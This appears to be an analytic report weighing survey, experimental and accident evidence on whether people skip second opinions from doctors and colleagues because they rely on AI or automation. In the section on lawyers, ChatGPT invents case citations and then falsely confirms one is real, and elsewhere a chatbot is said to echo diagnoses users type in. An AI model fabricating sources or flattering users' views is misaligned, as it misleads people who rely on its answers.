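KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026. In the survey, 29% said they had used AI for information or advice about their physical health in the previous year, and 16% said they had done so for their mental health. KFF asked both groups whether they had later followed up with a professional.

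The health policy group West Health and the pollster Gallup surveyed 5,660 adults between 27 October and 22 December 2025. According to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), a quarter had used AI for health information or advice. Those who had done so in the past 30 days reported whether the AI's answer had led them not to see a provider they would otherwise have seen.

In May 2026, KFF (2026) surveyed another 2,480 adults and asked those who get health information from social media how often they verify it with a doctor.

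| Survey | People it covers | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, February–March 2026 | Used AI for physical health in the past year | Did not follow up with a doctor or other provider | 42% |
| KFF, February–March 2026 | Used AI for mental health in the past year | Did not follow up with a mental health professional | 58% |
| West Health and Gallup, October–December 2025 | Used AI for health in the past 30 days | Skipped a visit they would otherwise have made, because of the AI | 14% |
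| KFF, May 2026 | Use social media for health information | Do not check with a doctor at least most of the time | 64% |

KFF's figures for AI users come from samples of 407 and 234 people, with margins of error of 6 and 8 percentage points respectively. The true share who did not follow up on their mental health could therefore be between half and two-thirds.

West Health projects the 14% to roughly 14 million Americans, which doesn't fit its estimate that 66 million have ever used AI for health, since 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. It also reports that 84% of recent users "still saw" a provider. That would be an unusually high number of visits if they all took place within the 30 days, so some of these people may have meant only that AI had not discouraged them from going.

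### Visits that would not have happened anyway

KFF's 42% is three times the West Health-Gallup figure, largely because the two pollsters asked different questions. A person who did not follow up with a doctor has not necessarily given up a second opinion, because she might not have gone anyway.

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about a physical complaint and 42 of them do not see a doctor afterwards. If 30 of the 42 would have stayed at home anyway, the chatbot replaced only 12 visits. If 15 of the other 58 went only because the chatbot urged them to, the net effect was three more visits. KFF's percentages would be the same whether or not the chatbot caused those 15 visits.

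The West Health-Gallup question comes closer to testing Packin's claim, because it is about visits that people would otherwise have made. But respondents have to guess what they would have done without the AI, and the published results don't include a matching figure for visits that AI prompted. AI probably did prompt some visits, since 22% of AI users said it had helped them identify health problems earlier. In the Sichuan hospital experiment, access to a chatbot did not make patients miss more appointments, but they had all booked before they received the link.

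Many complaints also need no second opinion. PBS quotes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and doesn't necessarily have time to see a doctor about something she feels is minor. If she has a cold, a doctor's advice would hardly change what she does about it.

In KFF's March poll, 16% of all adults had used AI to help them decide whether to see a doctor or seek medical care. That is more than half of those who had used it for physical health. If a chatbot advises one of them to wait a few days and she recovers, she counts as someone who did not follow up, even though a nurse might have given the same advice. But patients cannot always tell which complaints are minor, and a patient who asks a chatbot to decide that is relying on it for the most important judgement.

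The mental health figure is even harder to interpret. More than half of those users had talked through personal concerns with the AI as they might with a companion. Someone who tells a chatbot about a bad day may not have received any advice to check. A person who later mentioned her anxiety to her family doctor might not have counted that as seeing a mental health professional.

The social media figures suggest that people also fail to check information from other people. Only 36% of people who get health information from social media said they followed up with a doctor every time or most of the time, and 21% said they regularly checked a government health website. Most of what they see on social media comes from other people, including people with the same illness. The figures cannot show whether AI users check more or less than social media users, because KFF asked AI users whether they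 had followed up and social media users how often they did.

### The reasons patients give

In KFF's survey, people who had used AI for physical or mental health mostly gave reasons other than considering it the better expert. Wanting quick information or support was a major reason for 65%, while 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 36% felt more comfortable looking up health questions privately. If people stopped at the chatbot because they thought it had more expertise, one would expect them to say so.

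Only 18% said a major reason was that they felt the information was as reliable as what a provider would tell them. Another 47% called it a minor reason, so the belief is common. Packin describes a stronger belief, that the advice is better than a doctor's.

The two polls also differ on how far users trust AI. In KFF's poll, 69% of those who had used it for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information. In Gallup's survey, reported by Raynes and Maese in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, only 33% of recent users trusted the information, while 34% distrusted it and the rest did neither. Much of the gap may come from the neutral option in Gallup's question, which lukewarm users could choose. Even so, a third of Gallup's recent users had consulted a source they distrusted, so they were not treating it as a superior expert.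 Neither report shows whether the users who trusted AI most were also the ones who did not see a doctor.

Some people turn to AI because they cannot afford a provider or get access to one. In KFF's poll, 19% of users said that being unable to afford a provider was a major reason for turning to AI, and 18% cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. (In the May poll, 17% of social media users gave either cost or access as a major reason for using social media.) Among AI users under 30, 38% gave the lack of a provider or an appointment as a major reason, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 32% of recent users with incomes below $24,000 had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more.

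Young adults also follow up less on physical complaints. KFF reports that 36% of adults under 30 had used AI for physical health and 21% had done so without following up, so about 58% of these young users did not see a professional. For users aged 30 and over, the figure is roughly 40%. Young users may be deferring to AI, but they may also be less likely to have a doctor. For mental health, the same calculation gives 57% for young users, almost the same as for users of all ages.

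### Questions that once went to colleagues

The most striking figures on workplace use are also among the least reliable. FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* reports a global survey in which 74% of employees who regularly use AI said they now ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague. In the same survey, 59% said they had sought second opinions from colleagues less often since they started using AI, which is closer to Packin's claim than any other survey figure.

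MyIQ, a company that offers online IQ tests, personality assessments and brain games, published the survey. It questioned nearly 22,500 adults in June and July 2026, according to TechRadar's *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions*. Neither magazine explains how MyIQ found them, and MyIQ did not explain how it found respondents in its press release for an earlier poll of 8,240 workers.

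A large sample does not make up for this. If MyIQ had drawn 22,500 people at random, its margin of error would have been less than one percentage point. But suppose half of all regular AI users had moved questions from colleagues to a chatbot, and these people were three times as likely as the others to take a survey about AI. The poll would show 75%, however many people answered it. KFF's smaller samples are better evidence because KFF recruited people at random, which makes enthusiasts less likely to be overrepresented.

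The wording adds to the uncertainty. The 74% may include people who redirected one question in fifty. The 59% depends on how accurately people remember what they did before they used AI, perhaps two or three years earlier. MyIQ cautions that its findings do not establish that AI weakens relationships at work.

Four other polls asked related questions. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* comes from a study with the accounting firm KPMG. The study surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries starting in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 poll of 1,106 employed Americans, for which Ipsos used a panel recruited by random sampling (Ipsos, 2026). The other two polls come from companies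 that sell software to personnel departments. Canadian HR Reporter's *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?* describes ELMO Software's poll, and *Redesigning Work* presents BambooHR's.

| Survey | Who answered | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| MyIQ | Employees who regularly use AI | 74% ask a chatbot questions they once asked a colleague |
| Melbourne Business School and KPMG | Employees in 47 countries | Half use AI instead of collaborating with peers or supervisors |
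| Epoch AI and Ipsos | Employed Americans | 20% say AI now does a task that once went to a coworker or contractor |
| BambooHR | Workers | 19% turn to AI first for workplace guidance |
| ELMO, in Canadian HR Reporter | 1,068 Australian employees | One in seven ask AI before a manager or colleague, and 42% ask a person first |

The results vary partly because of who answered, since regular AI users are bound to have moved more questions to AI than employees in general. The rest of the variation probably has much to do with the questions. Epoch AI and Ipsos have the best sample, but an employee who gives AI a spreadsheet to analyse is handing over work rather than asking for advice. ELMO and BambooHR asked whom people consult first, but an employee who asks AI first may well get a second opinion from a colleague.

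Melbourne Business School also reports that 66% of employees said they had used AI output in their work without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The first figure includes both people who skipped a check once and people who never check. Epoch AI also reports 66%, but as the share of AI outputs that workers used unchanged or with only minor edits. That is weaker evidence of carelessness, because someone who reads a draft closely and finds little wrong with it will also make only minor edits.

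### Anthropic's engineers and researchers

Anthropic (2025), which makes the chatbot Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them about how they work with Claude. Claude had become the first place they took questions they once asked colleagues. One employee reported asking far more questions than before and taking 80% to 90% of them to Claude.

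The number of questions this employee asks colleagues may have fallen by less than 80% to 90%, because the employee may now ask more questions overall. Someone who asks three times as many questions as before and takes 85% of them to Claude still asks colleagues 45% as many as she used to. Another employee depended on the team 80% less but called the remaining 20% crucial, and talked to them about it. Keeping human advice for the questions that AI handles badly makes sense if people can tell which questions those are.

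About half of those interviewed said that collaboration in their team had not changed, but others missed working with colleagues as they used to. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but conceded that they now learned faster and got better answers. Someone else disliked hearing "have you asked Claude?" so often. The same pressure may exist elsewhere. Centrum.cz's *AI vytvořila v práci nový strach* describes a poll of 10,417 workers by Use.AI, a company that sells access to several AI models. In the poll, 49% felt that colleagues or managers expected them to try AI before asking a person. An employee under that pressure might stop asking her colleagues even if she still thinks their judgment is better than the AI's.

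One engineer's account resembles Packin's theory. The engineer compared learning to trust Claude with learning to trust Google Maps, used at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute, on the assumption that the app had considered all the options. But more than half of the staff surveyed said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work to Claude, and many described checking what it produced. A security engineer recalled that Claude had proposed something clever but dangerous, and that only someone with experience would have noticed the danger.

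The evidence about colleagues is weaker than a reader might infer from the report's numbers. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire for the 132 employees, has no question about asking other people, so that part of the report rests on interviews with the first 53 people who responded. The questionnaire also begins by asking for the employee's name, and Anthropic sells Claude, so staff had some reason to flatter it. But saying that they have less contact with colleagues because of Claude is not obviously flattery, and I see no reason to doubt those remarks.

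### Checking a professional with a chatbot

People also consult AI after hearing from a human expert. TechSpot's *AI is driving an "expertise recession"* (2026) reports another Use.AI poll, in which 53% of 15,428 respondents said they use AI to check a professional's explanation before deciding whether they agree with it. Younger people were more likely to say that using AI had made it easier for them to challenge what experts tell them (70% of respondents aged 18 to 34, but only 49% of those who were 45 or older).

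The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* pointed out that Use.AI, which published a poll in July 2026, profits when people consult chatbots. It added that the poll's press release disclosed neither the sampling method nor the margin of error. Use.AI and MyIQ also issue press releases through the same public relations newsroom, so agreement between their polls is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected pollsters would be.

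The West Health-Gallup survey offers stronger evidence of the same habit. Among recent users of AI for health, 56% had used it because they prefer to do their own research after seeing a doctor. Only a quarter of adults had ever used AI for health, so this is at most 14% of adults in a month. Use.AI's 53% covers every profession and apparently no fixed period, so both figures could be right, but the smaller one is the safer guide to what patients do. Some of those patients were probably looking up side effects or unfamiliar words rather than doubting the diagnosis.

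When people check a doctor's advice with AI, many of them get a second opinion they would not have sought from another doctor. Packin should welcome this, because she argues that second opinions can come from algorithms, but she might be less pleased if patients accepted the chatbot's answer whenever it disagreed with the doctor's. A chatbot may also repeat the diagnosis that a patient types in, as one did when clinicians pasted in their own. But 46% of the AI users in the West Health-Gallup survey said it had made them more confident in talking to a provider or asking questions, so the chatbot's answer may lead some of them to talk to the doctor again.

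### No baseline, and no test of the advice

None of these surveys recorded how often the same people consulted doctors or colleagues before they used AI. The Melbourne researchers come closest, because they had also surveyed 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, but their published comparison does not cover how often employees ask each other for help. Between the two surveys, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while trust in AI tended to fall. This counts against any theory that people rely on AI more because they trust it more.

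A baseline for health would have to include web searches. Raynes and Maese report that 55% of recent users had used AI built into a search engine, such as Google's summaries. Many of them would presumably have searched for their symptoms in 2020 too, but read a web page instead. Without knowing how many people saw a doctor after reading a web page, nobody can tell whether AI summaries have made them less likely to go.

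The surveys also contain no independent measure of whether the AI's advice was right. In KFF's March poll, 92% of people who had used AI for physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 11% of recent users said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe. Both figures depend on the patient's own judgement, and a patient who has asked nobody else will find it hard to spot a mistake. The 14% who skipped a visit may include people who avoided an unnecessary appointment and people who missed a diagnosis. To distinguish these groups, researchers would need doctors to review the chatbot conversations alongside the patients' later medical records.

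Researchers can still collect a baseline by asking adults who don't use chatbots how often they seek second opinions from doctors and colleagues, then asking them again after some have started using one. Pew found that 49% of American adults now use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society*. Most non-users are 50 or older, so the results might not apply to the young adults who rely on AI most.

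## Automation complacency: laboratory studies and accident reports

Researchers can measure how often operators of automated systems check a machine's output by making a simulated machine fail and seeing who notices, whereas surveys rely on people's own estimates. But participants in these experiments monitor a machine over time, so the results may not apply to someone who asks a robo-adviser or a chatbot a question.

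### Making the machine fail

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the experiments that established the effect. Forty people operated a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they steered by hand, managed the fuel and monitored a set of gauges, all at the same time. An automated routine was supposed to deal with malfunctions shown on the gauges, and participants had to catch any it missed.

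The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for others. Participants with the switching routine caught about 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the constant routine caught about 33%. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes.

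The constant group included people whose automated routine missed nearly half of all malfunctions. Unchanging machine behaviour therefore seems to have been enough to make people inattentive, even when the machine performed poorly.

The lapse in attention could outweigh the benefit of a better machine. The better constant routine caught 14 of 16 malfunctions, and an operator who caught a third of the other two would bring the total to about 14.7. The switching routine caught only 11.5 on average, but an operator who caught 82% of the rest would bring the total to 15.2. This comparison assumes that people were equally inattentive with the good and the poor constant routines, and it ignores their performance on other tasks.

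When participants only had to watch the gauges, they caught failures efficiently however reliable the routine was. They could still notice failures, but had been giving their attention to the steering and the fuel. Eye-tracking studies that Merritt and colleagues review support this explanation, because operators who missed failures had looked less at the automated part of the display. Moving that part to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem, so people can apparently have a gauge in view without attending to it.

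### Experts, training and a first failure

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention. In both cases, evidence of the error is available but gets too little attention. A complacent operator attends to other tasks and misses a failure. Someone who follows bad advice may never have looked at the underlying information, or may have looked without taking it in.

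Experts are prone to both complacency and automation bias. According to the review, simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias, in individuals or in teams. Training can still reduce automation bias, though. In Skitka's flight simulations, training students about typical errors led them to follow fewer wrong instructions, although two-person crews did no better than individuals.

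Experiencing a failure may reduce complacency more than hearing about one. Parasuraman and Manzey describe a loop in which an operator learns from each uneventful session that nothing bad happens when she doesn't check. The loop breaks when she notices a failure. Manzey had tested this in a 2008 experiment with Elin Bahner and Anke-Dorothea Hüper. Twenty-four people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults, and the researchers recorded how much of the relevant information each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis. Participants didn't have to monitor the aid for lapses, so the task was close to taking advice.

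Participants generally checked the aid's diagnoses too little. Those who had seen some of the aid's errors during training checked more, though still not everything. Participants who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked least, but some people checked too little and made no error, which is presumably why the habit persists.

### Newer experiments with imperfect aids

Recent studies often find that people follow an aid less often than its accuracy warrants. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, describe an earlier experiment in which students steered a simulated ship away from collisions. The aid was right 87% of the time, but students followed it only 71% of the time. When they followed it, they passed the other ship at more than twice the distance.

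In the first of the two new experiments, 72 students used a similar aid, which gave the wrong direction in 4 of 32 cases. Students followed the aid more and steered more safely when the instructions explained what it took into account. In the second experiment, displaying the aid's confidence in each recommendation did not help. Students followed the aid less on harder problems, apparently because it made more errors on them and students came to trust it less.

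These results do not contradict the 1993 experiments. The students had a single task, knew the aid was imperfect and saw a score after each manoeuvre, all of which should discourage complacency.

Pharmer and colleagues found only low correlations between how much students trusted the aid and how often they followed it, and they cite an analysis of earlier experiments in which the correlation across individuals was not significant. In a survey of 475 people by Merritt and colleagues, attitudes to monitoring helped to predict how often respondents said they would check a machine, even after allowing for their general tendency to trust machines. Packin infers that people who have confidence in algorithms will fail to look elsewhere, but this has weak support even in the field from which she borrows the term "automation bias".

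An aid can also distract people. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, had 36 students sort shapes into circles and ellipses. One aid was right 82% of the time and another 50%, no better than chance. Students answered more slowly with the 50% aid than with none.

Zhang and colleagues excluded four of the 36 students from the analysis because those four got most of the difficult shapes wrong when the better aid misled them. The researchers took this as a sign that the students were not engaged. But relying too much on the aid would produce the same errors, so the experiment may understate overreliance.

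### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket, Massachusetts, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The official investigation, the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), found that the ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. (The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board.)

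About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading without accounting for drift. The only signs were a one-second series of chirps and the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the officers' console. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to recognise the change, so it steered by the estimates for more than 33 hours while the wind and sea pushed the ship west.

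The crew had two checks that could not work. An alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's estimate. But both positions were calculated by dead reckoning from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed. The officers also plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver.

The ship had a working Loran-C receiver, which calculates position from radio stations on land and could have served as an independent check. After the grounding, it showed the correct position. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, because if the ship drifted at a steady rate, it was about 14 miles off course by 5 p.m. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the systems.

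The ship's master asked two officers about the buoys along the route, and both confirmed them, but both were relying on the failed GPS. He asked the chief officer three times about the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The chief officer had detected a buoy on radar where the GPS led him to expect it, but he did not check by sight which buoy it was. It was probably a different one, marking a wreck some 15 miles away. The master asked the second officer twice about the next buoy. The second officer said he had seen it although he had not, partly because the GPS showed the ship on course.

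The lookouts had independent information. They reported a yellow light, then several red lights not normally visible from the proper shipping lanes, and finally blue and white water directly ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action.

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first in its statement of probable cause, followed by inadequate training, flaws in the equipment and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. The officers had some reason to trust the GPS, which had worked well for more than three years. Its earlier faults had usually set off the alarm, so they had learned to wait for the alarm instead of reading the screen. They had also left a depth alarm at zero, its harbour setting. The usual setting of three metres might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

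The NTSB cites the 1993 experiments as evidence that people monitor automation poorly, but participants who only had to watch gauges did well, whereas the officers had little to do and still missed the failure. The participants also spent only half an hour watching a machine that failed repeatedly, so their performance is a poor guide to how people behave after years of watching one that hardly ever fails. The autopilot's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked perfectly.

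### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

Packin gives a military example of automation bias. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. In Packin's account, the crew trusted a computer system that had recorded the airliner as an F-14 fighter, despite evidence that the system was wrong.

The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), reported instead that the ship's combat system, Aegis, collected accurate data and was not built to identify types of aircraft. A crew member identified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 after his equipment picked up a military transponder code that the ship associated with those aircraft. The airliner was not transmitting that code. He had pointed the equipment at the airfield,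 which military aircraft also used, and it did not follow a moving target automatically, so the signal may have come from another aircraft.

The crew also got the altitude wrong. The airliner was climbing, but in the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, an officer reported it was descending. Three others on watch agreed with him, though the inquiry could not establish whether they had reached that view independently. The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* says the ship's screens clearly showed the correct information. The Navy had an interest in defending an expensive weapons system, but the recorded data support the Navy on this point. The crew would have known the aircraft was climbing if they had believed the altitude on their screens.

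The system did contribute to the confusion. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the captain, Will Rogers, asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474, and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. The computer had reassigned that number to a US Navy jet, and the answer accurately described that jet instead of the aircraft Rogers meant.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. They were in a gun battle with Iranian boats, they had intelligence warnings of an operation around the Fourth of July, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to the airfield the airliner had just left. The captain had less than five minutes to decide. Under that pressure they seem to have interpreted ambiguous and even contrary data as signs of the attack they feared. Automation bias in the strict sense describes only the first step, when a crew member relied on a misleading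 transponder reading instead of looking further. Even that step may not have been decisive, since the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the crew would probably have treated an unidentified contact the same way.

Events on a nearby ship fit Packin's theory better. David Carlson, captain of the USS *Sides*, noticed that the aircraft was climbing and not giving off an F-14's electronic emissions, and judged it to be an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he did not pass this on because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its Aegis radar, had a better picture. Confidence in a superior machine thus kept him from giving a correct second opinion, though Packin's theory is about the person who should have asked for one.

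### Lawyers who cite cases that do not exist

Public records now include cases in which lawyers failed to check a chatbot's output. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, said he had not realised that ChatGPT could make up cases. His attempt to check, like the alarm on the *Royal Majesty*, relied on the system being checked. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was.

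The case made headlines around the world, but filings with invented citations continued. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about these and similar AI errors. By November 2025 it had more than 500 entries from several countries. Many involve people without a lawyer, who may never have heard of the problem.

Courts have found that lawyers often assumed someone else had checked the work. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case, a lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm, who used it in a brief without knowing that AI had been used. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong. Nobody at either firm had checked them, and the firms had to pay about $31,000. In England the same year, the High Court considered a filing in which a solicitor cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. He had relied on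 research by his client, who had used AI.

Lawyers can look up a citation without a second opinion. At five minutes each, checking all 27 citations in the California brief would have taken two and a quarter hours. That would be inconvenient the night before a deadline, but these lawyers had much more time than the captain of the *Vincennes*. Their clear professional duty and the wide publicity were not enough to make them check.

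### What a collection of failures cannot show

Such cases alone do not show that neglecting to check causes disasters. If officers skipped the Loran comparison on 90% of all voyages, about 90% of groundings would follow a skipped comparison even if the comparison made no difference. To measure the danger, investigators would also need to know how often officers skipped it and arrived safely. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* may have navigated in much the same way on many earlier voyages.

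The database of invented citations has the same limitation. It omits fake cases that lawyers caught before filing and those that no judge or opponent noticed. A rising count could mean that lawyers are more careless, that more of them use AI or that courts are better at spotting its errors. Charlotin's figures show that the problem persists, but they don't measure what share of AI-assisted filings contain fake cases.

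Investigators also know the outcome. A yellow light off the port side looks like an obvious warning to someone who knows the ship was heading for a shoal, but the second officer had presumably seen many lights at sea that meant nothing. Case reports are still good evidence of how a check can fail, and the *Royal Majesty* report traces the shared source behind the failed checks in more detail than most experiments could.

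### Watching a machine and taking advice

A ship's officer and an investor with a robo-adviser have some things in common, but their situations differ in ways that affect how often one would expect them to check the automation.

| | Officer monitoring an autopilot | Investor taking a robo-adviser's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Past reliability | Usually high | Often thought to be high, but hard for the investor to judge |
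| Cost of checking | Attention, or a walk to another screen | Time, perhaps a fee |
| Time to act | Sometimes only minutes | Usually days or weeks |
| Competing tasks | Part of the job | Can often wait |
| Duty to check | Yes | None |
| Asking another person | Colleagues are on board and must report problems | A separate choice |

Rare errors make it hard to learn from experience. Suppose that a service gives advice once a week, that one recommendation in 200 is wrong, and that the user checks one in ten at random. She will find an error on average once in 2,000 weeks, or about 38 years. Until then, her checks will seem a waste of time. Showing people examples of a system's errors, as Bahner and colleagues did in training, may therefore help. The experiments on trust support this, since people generally relied less on an algorithm after feedback revealed its mistakes.

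The effect of competing tasks carries over less completely, though it probably applies to an employee who reviews an AI's work between meetings or a doctor on a busy ward. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, report that users of imperfect decision software are least likely to catch its errors when the software has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is ending. They add that automation bias seems to be strongest when the machine classifies a case as normal, which is when a doctor has least reason to look again.

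But an investor with a free evening is more like the participants who had only the gauges to watch, and they were good at catching failures. If she still accepts bad advice, the kind of complacency seen in the operators is probably not the reason. The people who followed a chatbot's wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's reasoning tests also had only one question to answer at a time. Giving people more time or fewer distractions should therefore help a busy employee more than it helps the investor.

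Consumers can also learn only a limited amount from the accidents, because the people involved were under time pressure. The captain of the *Vincennes* had no time to commission a review of the evidence, while an investor can nearly always wait a day. The detection rates from the 1993 experiments do not transfer to investors either, because they come from people watching gauges over repeated half-hour sessions. They do not show that investors miss two-thirds of a robo-adviser's errors.

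The lesson about shared sources transfers well because it depends on where the information comes from, not on the operator's state of mind. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* repeated the GPS position to the master, much as a broker might read an investor the robo-adviser's own output. Asking "How do you know?" as well as "Is this right?" would help in both cases. On the ship, the chief officer would have had to admit that he had not seen the buoy.

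Research on operators provides the least evidence on the part of Packin's claim about asking another person. The laboratory studies mostly test people who work alone, or crews already assigned to the same task, so participants do not decide whether to seek someone out. On a ship, rules also largely determine when an officer must consult someone. The master's standing orders required the second officer to report that he had not seen the buoy, but he did not. An investor has no such orders, and no investigation will record it if she never asks anyone about her robo-adviser's recommendation.
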